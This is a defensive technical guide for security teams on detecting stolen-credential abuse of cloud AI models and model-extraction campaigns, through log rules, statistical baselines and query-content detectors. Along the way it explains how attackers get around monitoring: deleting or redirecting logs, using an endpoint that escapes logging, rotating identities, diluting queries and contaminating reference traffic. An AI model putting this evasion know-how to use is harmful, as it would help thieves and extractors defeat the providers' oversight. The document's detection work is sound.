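Attackers using stolen credentials have good reason to check whether an account saves prompts, which ordinary applications have little reason to do. A SOC can alert on `GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`, the API call that reads this setting, after exempting administrators and any security scanner that also uses it.

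Deleting the logging setting is stronger evidence. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete Model Invocation Logging Configuration* searches CloudTrail for that event. Splunk ships the rule disabled and warns that administrators doing maintenance can trigger false positives. The rule does not detect `PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`, which an attacker could use to redirect the logs or exclude text from them. Elastic's more general rule for this setting, mentioned in the discussion of Bedrock's logs, covers both events.

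By default, Splunk's rule runs once an hour and searches the period from 70 to 10 minutes earlier, so an alert arrives 10 to 70 minutes after the deletion. At the Jet Night case's rate of about $125,000 an hour, a 70-minute delay could cost roughly $146,000. A company that uses the rule for LLMjacking should run it more often.

Neither rule will help if the company never enabled invocation logging, because the attacker has nothing to delete.

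### A model-only key used for administration

Bedrock also has its own API keys, meant only for running models. Trend Micro says that short-term keys last up to 12 hours, while long-term keys give quick access with little setup. AWS creates a user for each long-term key, and that user's default permissions also let it delete models and change logging. Someone who steals the key therefore gets some administrative powers that the key's owner may not know about.

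CloudTrail sets `callWithBearerToken` to true on every call made with such a key. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* rule matches calls with this value that perform one of eight administrative actions, including deleting a guardrail (a content filter), deleting a custom model, and changing or deleting the logging settings. It runs every five minutes, has the same severity as the list-then-call rule, and also matches attempts that AWS denied. The main false positives come from approved automation that manages Bedrock with one of these keys.

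The rule raises few false alarms because an application that only runs models doesn't need to do any of these things. But it won't fire if the thief only runs models, or uses the key's permissions to create an ordinary access key and makes the changes with that.

### How the published rules compare

Prowler, an open-source tool that scans cloud accounts for security problems, has a check called *No potential LLM jacking activity detected in CloudTrail*. It measures how many different model-related actions each identity has used over a recent period. If the list had ten actions and the threshold were 40%, an identity would have to use five actions to exceed it. The check is suited to detecting an intruder who explores the service at length, but a thief who made 500,000 InvokeModel calls and nothing else would score only 10%.

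| Rule | What triggers it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic, list then call | Two successful calls with one long-term key within 15 minutes | Temporary credentials; no listing; a change of key |
| Datadog, several Regions | InvokeModel in more than one Region | A thief who stays in one Region |
| Splunk, logging deleted | One deletion event | Changes that stop short of deletion; a slow schedule |
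| Elastic, model-only key | An administrative action with a Bedrock API key | A thief who only runs models |
| Prowler | A wide variety of model-related actions by one identity | Heavy use of a single action |

The two Elastic rules and Datadog's complement each other well. Splunk's adds little for a company that already has Elastic's logging rule, and Prowler's is better suited to periodic checks than to urgent alerts. None of the published descriptions gives a measured true or false positive rate.

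### One incident, minute by minute

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a developer at the insurer accidentally publishes a long-term key with administrator rights. The SOC has copied the rules into its SIEM with their published schedules and added a first-use rule that runs every ten minutes. Records take five minutes to arrive. Datadog's rule checks them on arrival, and Prowler runs at 8 a.m.

| Minute | What the thief does | Which rule fires, and when |
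|---|---|---|
| 9 | Checks whose key it is | None |
| 10 | Lists models in three Regions, including the insurer's usual one | None yet |
| 11 | Sends a "ping" through Converse to a cheap model in each Region | Elastic's list-then-call rule and the first-use rule, at minute 20 |
| 14 | Deletes the invocation logging settings in the usual Region | Splunk's rule, at minute 60 |
| 18 | Creates a Bedrock API key and tries to delete a guardrail with it | Elastic's model-only key rule, at minute 25 |
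| 24 | Starts heavy use of an expensive model in all three Regions through InvokeModel, with the original key | Datadog's rule, at minute 29 |
| 360 | Continues | Prowler's check, if the variety of actions exceeds its threshold |

At the Jet Night rate of about $2,080 a minute, the bill would be around $10,000 when Datadog's rule fires, $75,000 when Splunk's does and $700,000 by the time Prowler's check runs. The alerts at minute 20 arrive before the heavy use begins, but they leave the night shift only four minutes to react. By then the thief also has a second key, so disabling the published one would not be enough.

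Gaps in the logs would change this timeline in different ways:

- If the SIEM receives CloudTrail records from only the usual Region, Datadog's rule cannot fire, because it has only one Region to count. The other rules still work here, but they would all fail if the thief avoided that Region.
- If the company leaves read-only events out of its trail to save money, it loses the model calls too. In Sysdig's sample record, CloudTrail marks InvokeModel as read-only. The list-then-call, first-use and several-Regions rules would then stay silent, and the earliest alert would come at minute 25.
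- If the SIEM drops CloudTrail's `additionalEventData` field during import, the model-only key rule has no way to recognise the key.
- If invocation logging was off from the start, Splunk's rule has no deletion to find. The other alerts still fire because they use CloudTrail, but investigators will have no prompts to read.
- If the thief runs the models through bedrock-mantle, the Bedrock address whose calls CloudTrail omits by default, the heavy use at minute 24 leaves no matching record. The earlier alerts are then the only ones.

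### Where the rules stop working

All these rules depend on the thief doing something the company's own applications do not. Suppose an intruder controls the insurer's claims server and uses its role to call the approved model. The identity, address, Region and model are all normal, and the intruder does not need to list models or change the logging settings. If the claims service makes 20,000 calls a day and the intruder adds 500, the total rises by only 2.5%.

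The 500 extra calls cost $5 a day at one cent each, but $1,000 a day if each is as expensive as those in the Jet Night case. That is five times what the claims service normally spends. If the SOC has baselines for tokens and cost, it can therefore detect a theft that it would miss by counting calls alone.

A hijacked gateway creates a similar problem because calls through it look like the company's own in the provider's log, and an intruder who controls the gateway may also be able to alter the gateway's log. Microsoft (2026) investigated an attack on a LiteLLM gateway, among other AI systems, in which the intruders wanted credentials and computing power to sell.

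Rules that follow one key over time miss attackers who use short-lived identities. Sugue describes an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted service accounts while watching the victim's billing page to measure the cost. Account creation is easier to detect than the accounts' model calls, so the SOC should alert when a new identity uses a model within an hour of being created.

The rules are also specific to AWS. An Azure equivalent of Elastic's list-then-call rule would need gateway records or Entra ID sign-in, because Azure's standard log doesn't identify callers who use an API key.

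## Finding abnormal usage against a baseline

An intruder who runs the insurer's approved model from the insurer's own server triggers none of the fixed rules for detecting stolen keys. The amount of use still changes, but a SOC can notice this only if it has a baseline, a statistical description of past use, to compare with new activity.

### What to measure

The SOC first has to choose whose usage the baseline should describe. A company-wide total can hide the theft of a single key. If 500 keys each produce 40,000 output tokens an hour, the total is 20 million, and a thief who generates another 60,000 an hour with one key raises the total by 0.3% but that key's usage by 150%.

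*ServeGen* (2025), a study of commercial model traffic, supports using a separate baseline for each client. Clients differed widely in request rate, burstiness and request length, but the largest behaved fairly consistently over 48 hours. *FineServe* (2026) found that request timing shifted markedly over longer periods, so baselines also need regular updates.

Credentials for cloud roles are temporary, so the SOC should group calls made with them by role rather than by key. A chatbot that serves a thousand people through one key needs a baseline for each user as well as one for the key.

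| Measure | Abuse it can reveal | Innocent reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Floods of short calls | A program that keeps retrying |
| Output tokens | Resale; bulk collection of answers | A new feature with longer answers |
| Cost | An expensive model; very long prompts | A planned move to a newer model |
| Error rate | Someone testing what a key can do | A faulty software release |
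| Number of models used | An intruder trying whatever works | Developers comparing models |
| Hours active per day | Resale to customers in several time zones | A new overnight job |

Output token counts are often more informative than request counts, because a request count treats a four-token reply to "ping" the same as a 4,000-token essay. Resellers and extractors both want the model's answers, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that users with similar request counts can impose very different costs. Google now gives its customers similar advice in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, where Nambi (2026) writes that requests per second no longer help to estimate a bill.

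Four weeks of hourly totals give 672 values per key. If a key is busy only in office hours, the SOC should compare 10 a.m. on a weekday with 10 a.m. on other weekdays, which gives 20 values. Comparing Tuesdays only with other Tuesdays would leave four values, too few to show what is normal.

### A threshold from the median

The simplest detector raises an alert when an hour's total is far above normal. "Normal" could be the average, and "far" could be several standard deviations, but one freak hour can distort both. The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) are more robust. Suppose five typical hours had these output tokens:

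30,000, 36,000, 40,000, 48,000, 90,000

The median, or middle value, is 40,000. The distances from it are 10,000, 4,000, 0, 8,000 and 50,000, and the middle one of those is 8,000, which is the MAD. In data that follow a bell curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so the threshold at six deviations is:

threshold = median + 6 × 1.4826 × MAD = 40,000 + 6 × 11,861 ≈ 111,000

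The ordinary standard deviation of the same five hours is about 23,900. This is twice the robust figure, almost entirely because of the one busy hour. A threshold calculated from the average and this standard deviation would be about 192,000.

A key that is idle most of the time has a median and MAD of zero, so its threshold is zero and any use raises an alert. A minimum threshold, such as 20,000 tokens, prevents this. The detector should also check the running total as records arrive instead of waiting for the hour to end. At the Jet Night thief's pace of about $125,000 an hour, the total would pass 111,000 tokens within seconds, and most of the delay in detection would come from the logs.

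### Adding up small excesses

An intruder who adds 60,000 tokens an hour to this key brings the total to about 100,000 and stays below the threshold indefinitely. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) can catch this because it remembers earlier hours. For each hour *t*, the SOC calculates how many robust deviations the total is above the median, and calls this z. It then updates a running score S:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

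Each hour, the detector subtracts an allowance k from the deviation before adding it to the score S. The score can't fall below zero, so a quiet night doesn't offset a later theft. The detector raises an alert when S passes a limit h. The intruder's 60,000 tokens an hour are 5.06 deviations above the baseline. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the score is 4.56 after one hour and 9.12 after two, so the alert comes in the second hour.

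This calculation treats the key's legitimate use as exactly 40,000 every hour. Real use varies. *XCHART Statement*, a page from a SAS Institute statistics manual, gives average detection times that allow for random variation. The table below uses the nearest values on either side of each theft and the earlier illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens.

| Extra tokens an hour | Robust deviations | Alert if legitimate use is constant | Average time with random variation | Cost of the extra output per day |
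|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 5.06 | 2nd hour | About 1.7 hours | $21.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 15th hour | 10 to 17 hours | $3.60 |
| 5,000 | 0.42 | Never | 38 to 142 hours | $1.80 |

In the last row, the excess is smaller than the allowance, so the score would never rise if legitimate use were constant. When legitimate use varies randomly, a run of busy hours eventually pushes the score over the limit, usually after several days. The sums of money are small, so the main reason to catch such a thief early is that the same key could cost far more later.

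*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university slides, recommends setting the allowance, k, to half the increase one wants to catch. A k of 0.5 therefore suits a theft of one standard deviation, or about 11,900 tokens an hour. According to the SAS figures, k = 0.25 with h = 8 would catch the 5,000-token intruder in 29 to 84 hours on average, but with more false alarms.

### The number of false alarms

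With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a key with no intruder sets off a false alarm every 930.89 hours on average, or about every 39 days. That sounds rare, but 500 keys produce 12,000 key-hours a day:

12,000 ÷ 930.89 ≈ 13 false alarms a day

If the SOC ran a separate CUSUM on each of the six measures above, it could get up to 77. Other settings change the balance:

| Allowance k | Limit h | False alarms a day, 500 keys | Average delay for a theft of 0.75 deviations |
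|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 13 | 17 hours |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 21 hours |
| 0.25 | 8 | 16 | 16 hours |

Raising the limit to 6 looks worthwhile because it removes more than half of the false alarms while adding about four hours of delay. The 60,000-token intruder would still trigger an alert in the second hour.

False alarms won't arrive at regular intervals. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, gives an example in which a false alarm comes after 370 observations on average, but the median is only 255. Many keys will therefore cause a false alarm well before the 370th observation, and some will go months without one.

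A breach of the six-deviation threshold should probably go straight to the analyst on duty. CUSUM alerts can wait for a daily review, where analysts first check the keys that also show a second signal, such as a new address.

### Correlated and skewed usage

These false alarm rates assume that each hour is independent of the last and that totals follow a bell curve. Real usage often breaks both assumptions.

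Busy hours tend to cluster. If a key's usage stays one deviation above its overall median for a ten-hour working day, the CUSUM gains 0.5 an hour and reaches its limit of 5 every evening. Comparing each hour with the same hour on other days removes most of this effect, but a deadline or a sales campaign can still raise usage for days. If neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further hour, the standard deviation of long-run totals is about 1.7 times what it would be if the hours were independent. False alarms could then be many times more frequent than in the SAS figures.

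Token totals are also usually skewed, with many ordinary hours and a few very large ones. Taking logarithms before calculating the median and MAD reduces the skew. Suppose the MAD of the natural logarithms is 0.2, which is roughly 8,000 tokens either side of 40,000. The six-deviation threshold then rises from 111,000 to about 237,000, so much larger thefts go undetected. The CUSUM loses less sensitivity. It still detects the 60,000-token intruder in the second hour, and it detects the 10,000-token intruder after 20 hours instead of 15.

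The published figures are only a starting point, so the SOC should run the detector on a few months of its own logs and raise h until the number of alerts is manageable.

### What AI agents do to normal usage

Heavy use at 3 a.m. is less suspicious when it could come from an AI agent, a program in which a model works through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) analysed two weeks of traffic on a large agent platform, with 11.7 million model requests. Agents started 35.8% of the tasks. These were spread more evenly around the clock than the tasks people started, which followed the working day.

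That could make some agents easier to monitor than people, because the same study found that tasks started by people varied more in size and timing. Other agents work in bursts. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which examined 24 hours of traffic from three applications, found that sessions spend far more time idle than working. *TraceLab* (2026) describes a similar pattern in coding agents, which call the model frequently and then pause while a person reads or decides.

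Suppose an agent produces 300,000 output tokens an hour for three hours a day and nothing otherwise. Its median hourly output is zero, so an hourly baseline is useless. Its daily total is a steady 900,000 tokens, and an intruder who adds 60,000 tokens every hour would raise that to 2.34 million. That increase is a clear signal, but the SOC may have to wait most of a day to see it.

Input token counts are an especially unreliable baseline for agents. *Vesta* (2026) explains that an agent resends its whole growing context with every request. If the first request has 5,000 tokens and each later one adds 2,000, a session of 20 requests uses 480,000 input tokens. A session of 40 uses 1.76 million, nearly four times as many for twice the work. Output grows roughly in line with the work, so it makes a steadier baseline. But most of an agent's cost may come from input, so the SOC still needs to monitor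 cost separately.

Giving each agent its own key helps more than any change to the formula, because the SOC can then compare each agent's usage with the jobs it was meant to do. If the insurer's overnight agent used a million tokens on a night when no claims were waiting, the SOC should investigate.

### Baselines that absorb an intruder

A baseline that updates itself can come to include the attack. Rosada (2026), in *By the time the invoice arrives, it’s too late*, describes how this happened to a cost detector at FOTC, a Google Cloud reseller. In July 2026 thieves used a client's account, which normally cost about $20 a day, to run up about $33,250 in a day. The detector scored that day at 842 standard deviations above normal. On the second day the score was 1.1, because the first day had entered the rolling baseline and raised both the average and the standard deviation. (Rosada gives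 the second day's spending as $14,200 in one place and about $650 in another. Only the larger figure fits a score of 1.1, since $650 would be below the inflated average.)

FOTC first tried to exclude abnormal days from the baseline. This failed because the second day's score was too low for the detector to classify that day as abnormal, so it stayed in the baseline and distorted it from the third day on. The company then changed how it handled alerts. A lower score can't reduce the severity of an open alert, and the alert closes only after several days without a new one.

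The first day of theft would have distorted a median less. In a 14-day window with 13 ordinary days and one at $33,250, the median stays at about $20. But after eight days of theft, most of the days in the window are theft days, so the median rises to their level.

Slow growth is harder to detect. A thief who increases their use by 1,000 tokens an hour each week is using 52,000 an hour after a year, more than the owner's normal use. But if the SOC recalculates the median each week from the previous four weeks, usage never exceeds it by more than about 2,500 tokens an hour. Few thieves in published cases have increased their use this slowly, but someone extracting a model might.

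The SOC can guard against this by also comparing each key's current usage with its usage three months earlier, and by asking the key's owner to approve any large rise in the baseline. Comparing usage with a business measure is better still, where one exists. If the insurer's output tokens per claim have doubled, growth in the number of claims can't be the reason. These checks won't reveal a thief who was already using the key when the baseline began, so the first review should cover the addresses and models involved as well as the amount of usage.

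### Detectors that cloud providers offer

The large cloud platforms can build some of these baselines for their customers. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* and Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* describe security alerts, while Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* and the AWS guide to Cost Anomaly Detection cover unusual spending.

| Detector | What it compares with past use | Documented delay | Main gap |
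|---|---|---|---|
| AWS GuardDuty AI Protection, cost harvesting | Average input and output tokens, for each identity and account | None given | Needs other unusual signals as well |
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud, volume anomaly | Requests and responses, for each AI resource | None given | A small theft can disappear in a busy resource |
| Google Cloud early anomalies (preview) | Estimated daily cost of each AI service | 20 to 40 minutes | Customers can't change the thresholds |
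| AWS Cost Anomaly Detection | Cost of each service or account | Up to 24 hours | Leaves out Claude models on Bedrock |

According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, GuardDuty collects records of model calls itself, so it works even if the customer hasn't set up a trail. It also has a separate alert for unfamiliar addresses, client software and models. Classmethod's *Amazon GuardDutyの新機能「AI Protection」を有効化してAIワークロードの脅威検知を試してみた*, a hands-on test in Japanese, gives a learning period of 7 to 14 days for both alerts.

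But GuardDuty raises its token alert only when the unusual volume coincides with other unusual signals. The intruder on the insurer's claims server, who uses the normal identity, address and model, may therefore never trigger it. The SOC most needs its own per-key baseline in this case. Both GuardDuty alerts also have low severity by default, so a SOC that imports only medium and high findings won't receive them.

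AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is a weaker choice for detecting LLMjacking than some advice suggests. *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* (Nuth, 2026) recommends connecting it to security alerts, and it became faster in November 2025, when it began comparing rolling 24-hour periods instead of incomplete calendar days (AWS, 2025). But AWS bills Claude on Bedrock as a third-party product, which the detector doesn't cover, and Claude was the target in the original LLMjacking case. The detector also needs ten days of history for a new service, so it can't help a victim who had never used Bedrock before the theft.

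None of this documentation gives a true or false positive rate. FOTC's experience is the closest to a published evaluation, and it covers few cases. In the July theft, the thieves used a stolen login to create 28 new keys and began using them twelve days later, at 13:45. The alarm came nearly 15 hours later, at 04:30 the next morning, because the billing data arrived late. The client had stopped the traffic by about 08:20. The theft cost roughly $1,800 an hour, so an alert within 40 minutes, which Google promises for early anomalies, would have come after about $1,200 in losses. Rosada also reports a false alarm, caused by a planned training run that raised one account's daily cost to 7.6 times its norm. The account manager confirmed the reason with the client within about 15 minutes.

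### Budget alarms

A budget alarm compares spending with a fixed amount, such as $500 a month. It is worth having because it needs no history and can cover charges that other detectors miss, including those for Claude on Bedrock. But it usually comes too late to prevent a large loss. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, so the whole Jet Night theft could have happened between two updates.

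Even a prompt alert may not look urgent. FOTC describes an earlier theft, in May 2026, at a company that normally spent about $500 a month on Google Cloud. Google sent warnings on the first day, but the first budget alert showed a sum that looked harmless, and the staff who should have read it were busy running an event. The company did not respond fully until three days later, when the bill had reached €500,960. An alert that gave the increase as a multiple of normal spending would have been harder to overlook.

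A developer posting as zanbezi reports in *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* that an €80 budget alert and a cost anomaly alert both arrived a few hours late. Recorded costs were about €28,000 when the team reacted, but the final bill was over €54,000 because some charges had not yet appeared. A SOC should therefore estimate the loss from its invocation logs rather than that day's bill.

Google now also offers spend caps, which pause a service when its estimated cost passes a monthly limit. Nambi says they take effect within minutes for AI services. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that enforcement isn't instantaneous and that customers pay for any excess. Each cap covers only one service in one project, so a company would need one in every project where a thief could switch on a model. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*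 describes an attacker who ran up that bill overnight with over 60,000 requests, despite a $1,400 spending cap.

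## Detecting extraction from the content of queries

If an extractor opens an account, pays the bill and sends a steady number of requests from the first day, the account never departs from its usage baseline, because that baseline was built from extraction traffic. A provider that can read the prompts may still detect the campaign by checking whether a set of queries resembles the sets its ordinary customers send.

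### Why one query is not enough

The prompt "Which antibiotics are unsafe in pregnancy?" in a provider's log could have come from a nurse, a student or an extractor. If the same account then asks the same kind of question about several hundred other drugs, the sender is less likely to be a nurse, although no single prompt in the series is suspicious.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) point out in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* that extractors often take their queries from Wikipedia text, published reading tests and medical questions, which resemble what customers send. They also tested two detectors that score queries one at a time, measuring the chance that a random extraction query gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50%. DATE, a detector of unusual text, scored 49.5%, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a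 query lies from the centre of normal traffic, scored 70.1%. Neither is accurate enough for classifying individual prompts, so content detectors usually score a whole traffic window, which is a batch of queries from one or more accounts.

### PRADA and SEAT

The early detectors protected image classifiers. *PRADA*, the best known, uses the distances between one client's queries. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, give this procedure:

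1. For each new image, find the closest earlier image that the model put in the same class, and record the distance.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard any that lie over three standard deviations from the average.
3. Use the Shapiro-Wilk test to measure how well the remaining distances fit a bell curve. A score of 1 is a perfect fit.
4. Raise an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

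The distances between ordinary images tend to follow a bell curve. Extractors at the time had few real images, so they made more by altering earlier ones in fixed steps, which made the same distances recur. On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA caught all three attacks tested, with no false positives. It caught two within 140 queries. The third took 5,560 because it began with 5,000 random images.

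The right threshold depended on the task. For a road-sign classifier, the threshold that avoided all false alarms missed one attack. A stricter threshold caught that attack but raised many false alarms when a simulated car sent successive pictures of the same sign.

SEAT (Similarity Encoder by Adversarial Training), published in 2021, trains an encoder to recognise related images and flags accounts that send too many similar pairs. According to Liu, Guo and Dong's summary of the original tests, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of harmless accounts, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

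Both methods work best when the extractor uses artificial queries. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on another defence, shows that PRADA is insensitive to attacks that send real images from an unrelated collection. Attackers can obtain natural text even more easily than real images. When Liu, Guo and Dong applied PRADA's original procedure to text, it flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, so an alarm did not help identify attackers. SEAT's original procedure flagged 14.3% of harmless users and 15.0% of attackers.

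### Comparing a window with known-good traffic

The detector that Liu, Guo and Dong propose makes no assumption about how extraction queries look. It tests whether a window of queries could plausibly have come from the same source as past traffic that the provider trusts:

1. Convert every query into an embedding.
2. Put 80% of the known-good queries in a reference pool and keep the other 20% for measuring false positives.
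3. Draw 1,000 pairs of batches from the reference pool and calculate how much the two batches in each pair differ.
4. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those differences.
5. Compare each incoming window with 20 reference batches of the same size, and average the results.
6. Flag the window if the average is above the threshold.

None of this requires examples of attacks. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In words, it is the average similarity between queries within the window, plus the average similarity within the reference batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two:

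MMD²(X, Y) = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here X is the window, Y is the reference batch, and no query is compared with itself. The function k gives the similarity of two embeddings. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The value σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The detector averages the results for four values of σ, at half, one, two and four times a typical distance between harmless queries.

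With some illustrative similarities, the calculation looks like this:

| Window | Similarity within the window | Within the reference | Between the two | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| All extraction queries | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| 10% extraction queries | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.003 |
| 5% extraction queries | 0.49575 | 0.500 | 0.4975 | 0.00075 |

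Dilution weakens the signal quickly because MMD² is proportional to the square of the attacker's share of queries. When that share is 10%, MMD² is a hundredth of its full size, and at 5% it is a four-hundredth.

### Results on 14 pairs of queries

Liu, Guo and Dong tested 14 pairs of attack and normal traffic, covering four families of extraction attack. Each window contained 1,500 queries. For every pair, they tested 50 harmless windows and 50 windows at each level of attack traffic. They repeated the experiment three times. They also adapted older detectors to use the same embeddings and windows.

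| Detector | False positive rate | Detected at 5% attack queries | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The false positive rate was 0.3%, lower than the 5% that might be expected from a 95th-percentile threshold, because each calibration score compares one batch with one other, while an incoming window's score averages 20 comparisons and so varies less. With one comparison per window, the rate was 5.3%. Five comparisons were enough to bring it down to 0.3%, so a SOC can save some computing time by using fewer than 20, but it still needs the averaging to keep false positives low.

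Detection was much worse than average for two of the pairs. At 10% attack traffic, the detector caught 61% and 51% of attack windows for these two, compared with at least 99% for the other 12. At 5% attack traffic, detection for the same two pairs was only 4%. In both, the attacker used Wikipedia text against a service that answers questions about written passages, so the attack and normal queries were close in subject.

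The Mahalanobis average is also misleading. On the medical pair, its false positive rate was 33.3% with a standard deviation of 47.1 points over three runs, which would result if one run flagged every harmless window and the other two flagged none. A SOC using this method might see no false alarms for weeks and then get alerts on everything.

Thirteen of the 14 pairs used a published dataset, such as film reviews or news articles, as normal traffic. Only the medical pair used real chatbot conversations. The results probably apply best to a model with one job, such as the insurer's claims model, whose normal traffic is also narrow. A general-purpose chatbot receives queries on almost every subject, so an extractor's queries are harder to tell apart from normal ones.

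### How large the window should be

Detecting diluted attacks requires large windows. On five representative pairs, the detector caught 1.2% of attacks at the 5% level and 4.8% at the 10% level with 100-query windows, compared with 74.4% and 93.6% with 1,500-query windows. The false positive rate stayed between 0% and 1.2% throughout. Larger windows help because random differences between two harmless batches are roughly inversely proportional to batch size, while the difference due to the attack stays the same.

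The choice of embedding model made less difference. Across five models, the detection rate at the 5% level ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%, and the false positive rate ranged from 0.3% to 1.7%.

A single account may take a long time to fill a window of 1,500 queries, or may never fill it. In the campaigns that used about 24,000 accounts to query Anthropic's models, the average account made only about 670 requests. The provider could use smaller windows for single accounts, since the detector caught nearly all undiluted attacks even in windows of 100, but an extractor who mixes in ordinary queries would then be much harder to find. The provider could instead pool several accounts in one window, but pooling unrelated accounts dilutes the attack.

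### When the reference traffic contains the attack

The method depends on the reference traffic being clean. To find out what happens otherwise, Liu, Guo and Dong put extraction queries into the reference pool and recalculated the threshold:

| Extraction queries in the reference pool | Harmless windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
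| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

This pattern arises because the signal is proportional to (ρ − c)², where ρ is the share of extraction queries in the window and c is their share in the reference. The signal depends on the size of the gap, not on which share is larger. If extraction queries make up 5% of the reference, a harmless window differs from it by five percentage points, so the detector flags it about as often as it would flag a 5% attack against a clean reference. A real 5% attack matches the contaminated reference and produces no signal.

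A sudden rise in alerts on long-standing customers may therefore mean that the reference pool is contaminated, rather than that all of them have started extracting. A campaign need not be enormous to contaminate a small provider's pool. The 100,000 prompts in the campaign Google documented would make up 5% of a pool of two million queries.

Slow campaigns create a similar problem for detectors that keep learning. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested three other content detectors against a campaign that grew gradually during the weeks used for calibration. Their detection rates fell from 80–98% to 0–32%. A threshold that allows 1% false positives is the 99th percentile of past scores, so the attack's own scores set the threshold once more than 1% of the past windows contain the attack.

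A permanently frozen reference becomes outdated as customers' interests change. Khilar found that thresholds set once on early weeks flagged 12% of later harmless weeks, against an intended 1%. It is better to keep a frozen copy beside the one that updates and investigate when the two give different results. The provider can also build the frozen copy from accounts it has good reason to trust, such as customers whose business it has checked, and add new accounts only after someone has reviewed them.

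### Queries from a natural pool

In October 2026, a group that included two of the detector's three designers published much less favourable results. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared defences at every stage of extraction, including some that alter or mark the model's answers. The query detection tests used two attacks of 1,000 queries each.

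SeqKD takes its queries from a fixed pool of existing prompts. Real chatbot users wrote 80% of them, and the rest came from public collections of questions on subjects such as mathematics and science. QEDKS generates its own queries. It expanded three seed questions into 498 queries from templates and 499 follow-up questions.

| Detector | SeqKD batches detected (fixed pool) | QEDKS batches detected (generated queries) | False positive rate |
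|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

The batches contained 50 queries instead of 1,500, but this alone can't explain the failures, because MMD detected every QEDKS batch of the same size. The main difference is where the queries came from. QEDKS produces questions with a common subject and wording, while most of the SeqKD queries are prompts that real people typed into a chatbot. If the harmless traffic also consists of such prompts, the similarity between the two groups is about the same as the similarity within them, and MMD² is close to zero.

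The detector might still catch SeqKD with a larger window, because a fifth of SeqKD's pool does not come from chats. Given 1,500 queries in the earlier experiment, the detector caught every window in which 25% of the queries belonged to the attack. Nobody has published that test for the SeqKD pool. An extractor who used only real chat prompts would remove this difference too.

The benchmark is also small. Each attack supplied 20 batches, so the 5% for PRADA and SEAT is one batch. The benchmark had only four harmless batches for measuring false positives, so PRADA's 25% is also one batch, and zero out of four is compatible with a true rate of about 50%. The figures are good evidence that the source of the queries matters, but a SOC can't use them to predict how many false alerts it will get.

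### Results on real chat traffic

Khilar tested the MMD detector under conditions closer to a provider's, using records of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each test covered a week of traffic that included a simulated campaign spread over 50 accounts, none of them busier than other accounts. Khilar set the threshold using whole past weeks of traffic, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Source of the campaign's queries | Weeks in which MMD detected it |
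|---|---|
| A generated mathematics dataset | 60% |
| A generated programming dataset | 32% |
| A narrow group of real prompts | 27% |
| A generated dataset on many subjects | 1% |
| Random real prompts | 1% |

The actual false positive rate was 11.6%. Both figures are much worse than in the original study, even though the campaign's accounts made up at least 14% of accounts in the window. The original study found nearly every attack at comparable shares.

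The likely reason is that real customers coordinate without meaning to. A homework deadline can lead hundreds of students to ask about the same problems, and a company may run one script from several accounts. Liu, Guo and Dong calibrated and tested on random batches from a fixed pool, which breaks up these groups and makes normal traffic look smoother than it is. The score is still informative. MMD caught 58% of the mathematics campaigns when Khilar set the threshold with hindsight to give exactly 1% false positives, although a real SOC has to set its threshold in advance.

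Customers who test models are a particular source of false alarms. In the same study, a harmless team that worked through a mathematics test from three or ten accounts triggered one of Khilar's own detectors in about 80% of weeks, as often as real extraction did. These detectors respond to an unusual concentration of topics, whatever the purpose. They can also miss extraction when the extractor wants something popular. One campaign that Anthropic disclosed targeted tool use and coding by AI agents, which many paying customers also want.

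Khilar proves a limit on any detector that uses queries alone. If harmless groups whose queries have the same statistical pattern as an extraction campaign appear in a share π of weeks, a detector with a false positive rate of α can catch the campaign at most α/π of the time. For example, if such groups appear in 20% of weeks and the SOC accepts a 1% false positive rate, it can catch at most 5% of these campaigns.

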